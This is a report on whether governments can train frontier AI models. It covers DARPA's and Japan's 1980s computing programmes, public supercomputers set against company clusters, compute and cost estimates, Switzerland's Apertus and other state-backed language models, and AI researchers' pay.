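DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman tell its history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). The agency wanted machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and it chose three military applications to demonstrate them: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic co-pilot for Air Force pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders plan battles.

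Under the plan, new chips would make faster parallel computers possible, those computers would run better vision and reasoning software, and the software would go into the three applications. DARPA expected the applications' needs to drive the rest of the research. But each part depended on advances in the others that nobody could schedule. In a 1985 demonstration, the vehicle took nearly 18 minutes to follow about a kilometre of road. It later went faster, but shadows and changing light still interfered with its camera-based vision.

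Much of the reasoning software consisted of expert systems, which apply rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists. These worked on narrow problems but failed in situations the rules didn't cover, which often arise in battle. DARPA's managers also changed several times, and in the late 1980s a new head of its computing office sharply cut funding for expert systems. The agency gave up on the self-driving vehicle, and by the early 1990s it had shifted to high-performance computing in general.

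Some of the smaller projects had more lasting influence than the main plan. The initiative supported Warp, a parallel computer that H. T. Kung's group at Carnegie Mellon built around the systolic array, the design Google later used in its AI chip. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau used Warp to train a small neural network called ALVINN, which learned to steer a van from a human driver's example. Speech researchers began testing their programs on the same recordings with the same scoring rules, so sponsors could see which approach worked best. AI researchers now compare nearly all their systems this way.

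DARPA's favourite example is DART, a program for planning military transport that grew partly out of this work and went into use during the 1991 Gulf War. Officials later said its savings had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in the previous thirty years. This is the agency's estimate of its own success, and without detailed accounts it deserves no more confidence than IDC's $356 figure.

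### Japan's Fifth Generation project

DARPA had persuaded Congress to fund Strategic Computing partly by pointing to Japan. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which were supposed to draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge, translate languages and hold conversations. Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips, so foreign governments took the plan seriously. Britain responded with the Alvey programme.

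The ministry set up a central institute, ICOT, and Japan's main computer makers lent it engineers. The government spent a little over 50 billion yen, about $400 million at the exchange rate when the project ended in 1992.

ICOT committed early to logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, if Hanako is Taro's mother and Taro is Ken's father, a rule about grandparents lets the computer conclude that Hanako is Ken's grandmother. ICOT designed special parallel computers to make such deductions quickly, aiming for between 100 million and a billion a second. By its own account, its last prototypes reached the lower end of that range.

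The project therefore came close to its hardware target but failed to produce computers that could converse or translate well. The main obstacle was writing down what the machine needed to know, rather than deducing things quickly, because ordinary language and common sense involve far too many facts and exceptions. By 1992 ordinary workstations could also run logic programs well enough, so the special hardware lost its advantage, as most purpose-built supercomputers did in those years. In the *New York Times* that June, Andrew Pollack reported that the project had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted.

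A more cautious plan might have funded several teams to try different approaches and moved money between them as results came in. ICOT's organisers had some reason to choose a single approach, which let engineers from rival companies work on compatible parts. But most of the project's software and hardware lost its purpose when logic programming failed to catch on.

The ministry released ICOT's software free of charge when the project ended. Researchers had already used one of its programs, a theorem prover called MGTP, to settle several open questions in algebra about whether certain structures exist. The institute also trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists in parallel programming, many of whom went back to the companies that had lent them.

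## How public machines and budgets compare with frontier training runs

Governments already own some very large computers. We can work out whether one of them could train a frontier model by dividing the number of operations in the training run by the number the machine performs each second, which gives the time the run would take. Reliable figures for both are hard to find, because developers rarely publish the size of their runs and owners advertise peak speeds that no training run reaches.

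### How companies overtook governments

Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, using company announcements, news reports and entries in the TOP500 ranking. They estimated each machine's speed by multiplying its chip count by the chip's advertised speed. The table gives the fastest known machine at four dates, with speeds in 16-bit arithmetic.

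| Date | Fastest known machine | Owner | FLOP/s | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 3.5 × 10^18 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2023 | Frontier | US government | 1.4 × 10^19 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI cluster | Meta | 2.4 × 10^19 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 2.0 × 10^20 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit. (A footnote in the paper puts Summit at 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is a misprint.) A government still owned the fastest known machine in mid-2023, more than six months after ChatGPT came out.

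Companies then pulled ahead. Over the whole period, their leading machines became 2.7 times faster each year, while the leading public ones became 1.9 times faster. Over six years, that difference increases the ratio of company to public speed about eightfold. By March 2025, El Capitan, the largest known public machine, was 22% as fast as Colossus. Companies' share of total computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025.

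The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, so one newly discovered machine could noticeably change the totals. But governments usually announce what they buy and companies often don't, so the true private share is probably above 80%.

More recent figures show that the largest sites are still growing fast. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment, ahead of Colossus 2 with about 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, with about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI estimates the data center figures from satellite images, permits and cooling equipment, and expects about four in five of them to be within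 a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace held, the largest site in November 2026 had the equivalent of more than a million H100s, the Nvidia chips that made up most of Colossus. These figures are for whole sites, which their owners may divide among many jobs.

### Public machines at the end of 2026

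China's LineShine ranks first on the November 2026 TOP500 list, at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s (TOP500, 2026). But the list ranks machines by how fast they solve equations in 64-bit arithmetic, not by how fast they train AI models. In Pilz and colleagues' comparison, Microsoft's Eagle was only about a quarter faster than Japan's Fugaku on the TOP500 test but nearly seven times faster in 8-bit arithmetic, because Fugaku has no chips designed for low precision.

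LineShine runs on Chinese processors with 304 cores each (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026), and its 64-bit score does not show how quickly it could train a large model. El Capitan is a safer choice as the largest public machine for AI because it leads a separate test that allows lower precision, with 1.67 × 10^19 FLOP/s (Открытые системы, *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500*, 2026).

| Machine | Site | AI chips | Status | Who uses it |
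|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore, US | about 45,000 AMD | running | nuclear weapons laboratories |
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | about 24,000 Nvidia | running | European researchers |
| Alps | Lugano, Switzerland | 10,752 Nvidia | running | Swiss researchers and partners |
| Isambard-AI | Bristol, UK | 5,448 Nvidia | running | British researchers |
| Lux | Oak Ridge, US | over 4,000 AMD | running | half for US science, half for paying users |
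| Equinox | Argonne, US | 10,000 Nvidia | planned | US researchers |
| Solstice | Argonne, US | 100,000 Nvidia | planned | US researchers |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge, US | number not announced | due in 2028 | US researchers |

Every operational machine in the table is shared. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists JUPITER as the first machine outside the United States to reach 10^18 FLOP/s on the ranking's test. But researchers from many fields and countries compete for time on JUPITER.

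Public money bought the first four machines. The Department of Energy is acquiring the newer American ones through partnerships in which suppliers also invest. It announced Lux and Discovery in October 2025, at a combined cost of more than $1 billion, according to TechInformed. Lux is the first big addition for the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science.

AMD is paying part of the cost of Lux, and the government gives it access to the machine in return. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission (a node is a group of eight chips, and a node-hour is one node working for an hour). The other half is for paying users. AMD uses some of that half for its own development and testing, and brings in other customers.

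The department planned Lux for early 2026, and in November it entered the TOP500 in 14th place. StorageReview reported that funded projects would start using it in October. Even with the delay, a year from announcement to use is short for a public supercomputer.

Equinox and Solstice are less certain. The Department of Energy promised in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* that work on Equinox would start immediately and the machine would arrive in 2026. But Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both machines as still being planned. It is also unclear how the partners will divide the cost of Solstice. The nuclear weapons agency plans two more machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise will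 build them with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

Announced speeds for these machines can be misleading. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gives Equinox and Solstice a combined 2,200 exaflops, or 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The two machines have 110,000 chips between them, so this works out to 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s per chip, nearly nine times what a Blackwell chip can do in 16-bit arithmetic. The figure must refer to arithmetic on much shorter numbers, which is useful mainly for running finished models. In 16-bit arithmetic, Solstice would reach about 2.25 × 10^20 FLOP/s, slightly more than Colossus in March 2025.

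### How much computing a run needs

A simple formula gives the approximate training compute C of a language model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words and word-fragments) in the training data. The 6 is about how many arithmetic operations training takes per weight for each token.

To make a prediction, the model multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. The training program then works backwards from the error. For each weight, it calculates how a small change in the weight would have altered the error and adds the result to that weight's gradient, which takes another two operations. It also calculates how a change in the incoming number would have altered the error, because it needs this result to adjust the weights in earlier layers of the network. This takes two more operations,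 for a total of six per weight.

For example, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to each other, which grows with the length of the text. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those N should count only the weights that a token uses. The formula also covers a single pre-training run, so it excludes experiments and post-training.

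The largest runs of 2025 took roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP, about what it takes to train a model with a trillion weights on 67 trillion tokens. Newer models do not necessarily need more. Based on what Anthropic's chief architect said about the 2026 Claude models, 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable upper figure for many current frontier runs, though other companies may use more. A smaller run may also depend on data that larger, unreleased models generated, and its total does not include the compute used for those models.

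### How long public machines would take

The running time T is the training compute divided by the speed the machine actually achieves:

T = C ÷ (chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a machine's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and failures interrupt the work. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% for company training runs. A public laboratory without much practice at such runs might get 30%.

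The Swiss machine Alps has 10,752 Grace Hopper chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilisation it performs

10,752 × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s

A run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP would take 1.24 × 10^8 seconds, or nearly four years, with nobody else using the machine. The table shows the same calculation for the other machines, also at 30%.

| Machine | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Days for 4 × 10^26 FLOP | Days for 10^26 FLOP |
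|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5.4 × 10^18 | 2,800 | 710 |
| Lux | 1.0 × 10^19 | 1,500 | 390 |
| Alps | 1.1 × 10^19 | 1,400 | 360 |
| Equinox (planned) | 2.3 × 10^19 | 690 | 170 |
| JUPITER | 2.4 × 10^19 | 640 | 160 |
| El Capitan | 4.4 × 10^19 | 350 | 88 |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 78 | 19 |
| Solstice (planned) | 2.3 × 10^20 | 69 | 17 |

These times could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. At 40% utilisation instead of 30%, Alps would need just under three years for the larger run instead of four. Training partly in 8-bit arithmetic would shorten the times further, while 15% utilisation would double them. El Capitan's score on the lower-precision test is about 38% of its 16-bit peak, so assuming 30% for that machine isn't unreasonably high, although the test involves solving equations, not training a model.

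El Capitan could therefore finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months, a normal length for a frontier run. By this measure, the US government already owns a machine big enough to train a model of the size Anthropic's architect described. El Capitan would need almost a year for the 2025-sized run. JUPITER, which is probably the best suited of European governments' machines, would need more than five months for the smaller run and 21 months for the larger.

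### Experiments, sharing and waiting

Three months on El Capitan would be enough for one final run of 10^26 FLOP, but not for the work that comes before it. If the final run took about a tenth of a public programme's computing, the share that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI's spending, the whole programme would need about 10^27 FLOP. That would take all of El Capitan's capacity for about 2.4 years, though a latecomer might need fewer experiments.

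Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company machines consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs of the time required. A developer could train its biggest model and still have most of its capacity left for experiments and serving customers. No public laboratory has a margin that large, even on the more favourable figure for current runs.

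Training takes even longer when projects share a machine. If Livermore gave a quarter of El Capitan to an AI project, the run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly a year. The science half of Lux provides 1.75 million node-hours a year, or 14 million chip-hours. At 30% utilisation that comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a single team that used all of it for a year would finish just over a third of the run.

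A machine that needs several years for a frontier run can't really do one, because even a patient laboratory would do better to wait for faster hardware. Suppose the laboratory could start a 3.9-year run today or wait a year for a machine 1.9 times as fast, the usual yearly improvement for leading public machines. The later run would take 2.1 years and finish 3.1 years from now, ten months sooner than the run begun today, and it would use newer methods.

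Slow purchasing has a similar effect. Oak Ridge expects Discovery in 2028, more than two years after the announcement. If the largest company site keeps doubling its capacity every seven months, it will have grown about thirteenfold between October 2025 and the start of 2028. A ministry would therefore have to order a machine far beyond the current frontier for it to match the frontier on delivery. However, the power needed for sites that large may slow the companies' growth.

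### Money and power

Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, cost about $600 million each. Quartz (2026), citing The Motley Fool, reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024. Projections for 2026 ranged from $600 billion to $700 billion. At the midpoint of that range, the four companies would together spend as much as El Capitan cost about every eight hours.

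That comparison exaggerates what a government would have to spend. Capital spending includes Amazon's warehouses as well as data centres, and much of the computing equipment runs finished models for customers. A ministry that wanted a model for its own staff would need far less equipment to run it. A fairer comparison is between El Capitan and one large training site. Pilz and colleagues project roughly $25 billion of hardware for a machine of about 1,000 MW, plus about $10 billion for the building. The total is almost sixty times the price of El Capitan. A rich country could pay it, but no energy department has bought a computer on that scale.

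A single run costs much less than a site. Turning the running-time formula around gives the number of chips for a chosen deadline:

chips = C ÷ (T × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

A laboratory would need about 19,000 Blackwell chips to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days at 30% utilisation, and about 76,000 for a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The first figure is less than a fifth of the number the Department of Energy plans for its Solstice supercomputer.

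A government could also rent chips. The smaller run needs about 93 million hours on H100 chips, so every dollar of hourly rent per chip adds $93 million to the cost. Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips is too expensive for most academics, but a ministry could afford it. The ministry would have to find a cloud company with that many chips free at once, and it might not want to put secret data on them.

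A laboratory that wants to keep up with companies needs a power connection the size of a city's, and it may wait longer for that than for the chips. The Frontier supercomputer needed 40 MW. Solstice is supposed to need 200 MW, about a fifth of what New Carlisle already has for its computing equipment. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that Epoch AI expects to reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

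## Language models trained on public supercomputers

The best-documented large language model trained on a public supercomputer is Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025 in versions with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. They trained it from scratch and published the data, code and intermediate copies of the model, so outsiders can check much of what they say about it.

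### The Apertus run

The largest model learned from 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, estimate that this took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million GPU hours, on up to 4,096 of the machine's 10,752 Nvidia chips. With 4,096 chips running, each one processed 723 tokens per second. A token took about 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP, so each chip achieved

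723 × 4.5 × 10^11 ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s

That is a utilisation of about 33%, not far below the 40% that Pilz and colleagues assumed for company runs.

Had the chips kept up 723 tokens per second each throughout, the run would have finished in 59 days. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think a repeat would realistically take about 90 days because of failures and other overheads, which lowers the effective utilisation to roughly 21%. The figure of 6 million GPU hours leaves out failures, downtime and the slow early stretches, so the real run used more. A ministry planning its first large run should probably allow 50% more time than the simple calculation gives.

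The run was still cheap by frontier standards. If a cloud company charged $2 per chip-hour, 90 days on 4,096 chips would cost about $18 million. The chips would use around 5 GWh of electricity. xAI's Colossus, running at 300 MW, uses that much in 17 hours.

### What went wrong on Alps

The engineers described their difficulties in April 2026 in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). Most of them work for CSCS, and some work for Nvidia or for Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which built the machine. They have an interest in presenting the project as a success, but they list its failures in detail.

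Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI developers to stay away. During data preparation, the team fetched the current file from a very large number of sites so that it could respect these requests. CSCS has a 400-gigabit connection, and outside internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack meant to knock websites offline. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, scientists on unrelated projects would have lost access to services they needed. CSCS has since changed its procedures and watches for such traffic.

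Storage caused more lasting trouble. The team first kept the 63 terabytes of training data on a file system that the whole centre shared. When other groups used that system heavily, the training chips had to wait for data, so two identical runs could go at quite different speeds. The engineers moved the data to solid-state drives, which handle many small reads well, and left the saved copies of the model on hard disks, which are good enough for long continuous writes. The problem returned when they trained the 8-billion-weight model, because a smaller model processes text faster and so needs data sooner.

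The team saved a copy every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. Frequent saving wastes time on writing, while infrequent saving loses more work in each crash. The standard rule for balancing the two is

interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If crashes become four times as common, the best interval is half as long.

Several faults were in the drivers and the operating system. Each Alps chip combines an ordinary processor with a GPU, and the two share their memory. Linux sometimes kept copies of recently read files in the GPU's part of that memory and failed to clear them, so training jobs ran out of memory on unpredictable nodes. CSCS began clearing these files before each job and rejecting any node with less than 90% of its GPU memory available. An Nvidia driver feature that moved data closer to the GPU made some processor cores behave erratically,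 and the engineers switched it off.

Another bug crashed whole nodes. A Linux developer had published a fix in 2022, but the latest Linux version CSCS had approved for Alps still lacked it. The engineers avoided the bug by patching Nvidia's driver, which was quicker than replacing the operating system.

Faults that hardly matter on a few nodes can stop a large job completely. When the team later tried reinforcement learning, its software picked network ports at random, and two programs on the same node chose the same port about 0.6% of the time. With 256 nodes, the chance of at least one clash was

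1 − 0.994^256 ≈ 0.79

so most large jobs would have failed. A small test would almost never have found the problem.

The network also slowed the run. Small control messages travelled in the same class of traffic as bulk data and got stuck behind it when the network was busy. The engineers gave the control messages the right priority, and the public networking library now includes that fix. The training program also exchanged gradients in many small batches, each with its own fixed delay. Combining them into fewer, larger batches reduced the waiting.

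Before these repairs, runs on 2,048 chips varied widely in speed and often restarted. Afterwards the speed was almost constant, with short dips when the program saved a copy or freed unused memory. Coles and colleagues plot the speeds but don't give averages, so the improvement can't be stated as a percentage. They report that with 4,096 chips, each chip did about 80% as much work as it would in a small group.

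Sharing Alps with other users caused scheduling problems as well as storage problems. CSCS also supports research in weather, climate and many other sciences. Its software divides the machine into separate virtual clusters, and staff can move nodes between them. They gave Apertus extra chips when its release date was near and fewer when other projects had priority, some of which were competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award. A storm also interrupted the lake-water cooling. Pre-training of the two models lasted from March to early August 2025, starting with the larger one.

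### How good Apertus is

Apertus did well against other models with published training data, but popular open-weight models were much better at most tasks. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on Apertus's successor, tested all the models in the same way, without extended reasoning. The table gives the resulting percentage scores.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen3.5 27B |
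|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Same, in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 83.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 59.9 | 72.4 | 74.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 85.0 | 74.5 | 96.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.3 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 71.2 | 74.3 |

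GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

The comparison with Llama 3.3 is the most informative. Meta released it nine months before Apertus, with the same number of weights, about as many training tokens and roughly 7 million GPU hours. Computing power therefore can't explain most of the difference. Post-training explains part of it, because the Swiss team had not yet used reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. But before post-training, Apertus already trailed the Llama 3.1 model of the same size, scoring 65.2 on MMLU against 75.9 for Llama before its own post-training, according to Hernández-Cano and colleagues. The data must also have mattered. About 40% of the Apertus training text was in languages other than English, and the team excluded a lot of material for legal reasons.

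Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026 (Swiss IT Magazine, *Apertus 1.5*). The team trained the existing 70-billion-weight model on another 2 trillion tokens of text, images and audio, then did much more post-training, including reinforcement learning. The model's mathematics score nearly doubled, and its score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 65.1 to 87.8, almost level with Qwen3.5.

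The model still does poorly on hard problems. With extended reasoning switched on, it solved 27.9% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics olympiad qualifier. K2 Think V2, a reasoning model of the same size from the United Arab Emirates, solved 84.6%.

People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by its first anniversary, but Ibrahim (2026), in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that weaknesses on key tasks limited its competitiveness. The team also lacked the feedback that companies get from their customers every day. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo, and Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*, says this gave the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time.

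### BLOOM

France had hosted a similar project three years earlier. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers led by the company Hugging Face, trained the model BLOOM on the public supercomputer Jean Zay between March and July 2022. BLOOM had 176 billion weights and covered 46 human languages. The team used 384 Nvidia A100 chips, and French research agencies donated the computing time.

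BLOOM matched the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, but it soon looked dated because its designers trained it on only about two tokens per weight. In March 2022, just as BLOOM's training run was starting, DeepMind showed that a smaller model trained on around twenty tokens per weight makes better use of the same computing power. Apertus was trained on more than 200 tokens per weight.

Apertus used about 17 times as much training compute as BLOOM, but it was further behind the largest training runs of its time. When BLOOM came out, the largest known run was Google's PaLM, which used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 6.5 times as much as BLOOM. The largest runs of 2025 used roughly 60 times as much as Apertus.

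### Other state-backed models

Governments elsewhere have supported models in several ways, often without using a public supercomputer. The table includes two older models for comparison. Most compute figures are estimated from the number of weights and tokens. Where a model uses only some of its weights for each token, the number it uses is in brackets.

| Model and year | Builder | Machine | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | From scratch? |
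|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | BigScience | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | yes |
| LLM-jp-3, 2024 | National Institute of Informatics, Japan | rented cloud | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | yes |
| ALIA-40b, 2025 | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 40 billion | 9.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | yes |
| EuroLLM 22B, 2025 | European consortium | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 22 billion | 4 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | yes |
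| Apertus, 2025 | ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | yes |
| Intern-S1, 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | own clusters | 241 billion (28 billion) | 5 trillion extra | 8 × 10^23 extra | no, from Qwen3 |
| K2-V2, 2025 | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | private cluster | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 | yes |
| A.X K1, 2026 | SK Telecom, Korea | company cluster | 519 billion (33 billion) | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | yes |
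| Sarvam 105B, 2026 | Sarvam AI, India | subsidised cloud | 105 billion (10 billion) | 12 trillion | 7 × 10^23 | yes |
| Apertus 1.5, 2026 | ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 2 trillion extra | 8 × 10^23 extra | no, from Apertus 1.0 |

European governments have relied most on public machines. Besides the Spanish and Swiss projects, German researchers trained Teuken at Jülich, and a team in Rome trained Minerva on Italy's Leonardo supercomputer. Both have only about 7 billion weights. On MMLU, Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured 49.0 for Teuken and 30.7 for Minerva, compared with 69.6 for Apertus and 65.3 for a preview of EuroLLM 22B. In February 2025, about twenty European organisations began OpenEuroLLM, a joint project with a budget of about €37 million. That would be reasonable for one run the size of Apertus, but the budget also has to pay for people and experiments.

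Japan has trained language models on both public and commercial machines. In 2024 a group of universities and companies trained a 13-billion-parameter model on nearly 14,000 nodes of the national supercomputer Fugaku. Fugaku has no GPUs, and the run used only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The National Institute of Informatics trained its much larger LLM-jp-3 on cloud GPUs, which it rented with government support.

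Korea and India have mostly left model training to companies. SK Telecom's A.X K1 was one of three models that passed the first round of Korea's national contest in January 2026. India's government gave the start-up Sarvam AI subsidised use of 4,096 Nvidia chips in 2025, the same number that Apertus used at its peak. Under such arrangements, the state does not have to adapt a supercomputer built for science.

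MBZUAI's K2-V2 has the best results among those of these models that have comparable scores. MBZUAI is a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi. K2-V2 has as many weights as Apertus and used slightly less training compute, but it scored 88.1 on MMLU and 72.4 on MATH. A publicly funded team can therefore train a much better model with a run of this size than the first Apertus team did.

China's state laboratories were early builders of large models. In 2021, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen worked with Huawei to train models of up to 200 billion weights on Huawei chips. China's best general-purpose models now come from companies, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading state laboratory, recently built its scientific model Intern-S1 by continuing to train Alibaba's Qwen3.

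### The distance from the frontier

Apart from BLOOM, the models in the table trained from scratch used between about 5 × 10^23 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest runs of 2025 used roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 60 to 750 times as much. Even a run of 10^26 FLOP, a reasonable upper figure for many 2026 models, would use about 13 times the total for Apertus 1.5.

Another way to measure the gap is to find an older company model that performs about as well and count the months between the two releases.

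| Measure | State-backed model | Earlier company model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Apertus, September 2025 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 30 months |
| MMLU | Apertus (70), September 2025 | GPT-3.5 (70), November 2022 | 34 months |
| MMLU | K2-V2 (88), December 2025 | GPT-4o (89), May 2024 | 19 months |
| AIME 2024 | Apertus 1.5 (28), July 2026 | o1-preview (45), September 2024 | at least 22 months |

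OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was probably the first released model trained with more compute than Apertus. The developers tested their models in different ways, so a difference of a few points in scores means little.

On this evidence, state-backed models trail the frontier by about one and a half to three years. The gap was probably larger in science. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month before Apertus, scored about 86% on a stricter subset of the GPQA questions, while Apertus did little better than guessing on the main set. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the frontier in December 2026, so a ministry that wants only capability would do much better to download an open-weight model.

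### Languages, copyright and openness

The Swiss team also wanted to support neglected languages, comply with data law and publish everything. None of these goals requires a model that performs as well as frontier models.

Apertus learned from text in 1,811 languages. It is strongest in those that companies neglect, such as Romansh, which is one of Switzerland's four national languages and has only some tens of thousands of speakers. Xu and colleagues asked bilingual raters to score translations from 0 to 100 without telling them which model had produced each one. For German into Sursilvan, the most widely used Romansh variety, the results were:

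| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 77.1 |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 51.8 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0 |

The raters were the researchers and people from their professional networks, but the differences are too large for that to matter much. The improvement also needed local help, and Persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha* (2026) reports that the Romansh umbrella organisation contributed through its own translation system. The canton of Ticino already uses an adapted Apertus for in-house translation, according to the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind the model.

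This advantage does not extend to widely spoken languages. Llama 3.3 beat both versions of Apertus on the multilingual knowledge test and even on questions about Switzerland. For a country whose language is common online, a better general model may be more useful than a national one. The case for public training is much stronger for languages with too few speakers to interest a company.

The team did more than most developers to comply with the law. It removed personal information and used only openly available data. It also deleted pages from older web collections if their owner had asked AI developers by January 2025 not to crawl the site. In a separate 2025 study, Fan and colleagues found that respecting such opt-outs caused almost no loss of general knowledge but some loss in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

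The team also tried to stop the model from reciting its training text. Models normally learn to predict every token in a passage, but Apertus used a variant of Goldfish loss, which skips some of them. A fixed calculation on the previous 50 tokens determines which ones to skip, so the same tokens are skipped whenever a passage is repeated, and the model can't easily learn the whole sequence.

This worked even for passages that the model had seen 128 times. It closely reproduced only 22 of 10,672 test passages, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. These works appear online in many slightly different layouts. An extra line break changes which words the model skips, so it can eventually learn them all from different copies.

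The designers intended Apertus to meet the data rules of the EU AI Act. Its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the Act would impose extra duties on a larger public model.

Apertus meets its aim of openness more completely than its other aims. Publishing everything does not by itself make a model weaker. K2-V2's developers also released their weights, data and training recipe, and K2-V2 beats both versions of Apertus on every test in the first table above, though only narrowly on questions about Switzerland.

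## People, data and know-how, and ways to catch up faster

Switzerland's Apertus took about as much computing to train as Meta's Llama 3.3 but did clearly worse on most tests, so chips are only part of what makes a model good. The rest comes from the people who build it, the know-how they seldom write down, and their data, all of which are harder for a government to buy than chips.

### Pay and hiring

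Most US federal employees can't earn a salary above about $197,000, the cap for 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the federal cap in total pay (roughly $400,000 a year), and senior researchers five times or more (roughly $1 million or more). A few people are offered far more. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. Much of this pay comes as company shares, which a ministry can't offer, and conflict-of-interest rules may force new officials to sell shares they already own.

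The pay rules are a bigger obstacle than the total cost of salaries. Two hundred researchers at an average of $1 million would cost $200 million a year, less than a hundredth of the $25 billion in hardware that Pilz and colleagues project for a leading training site.

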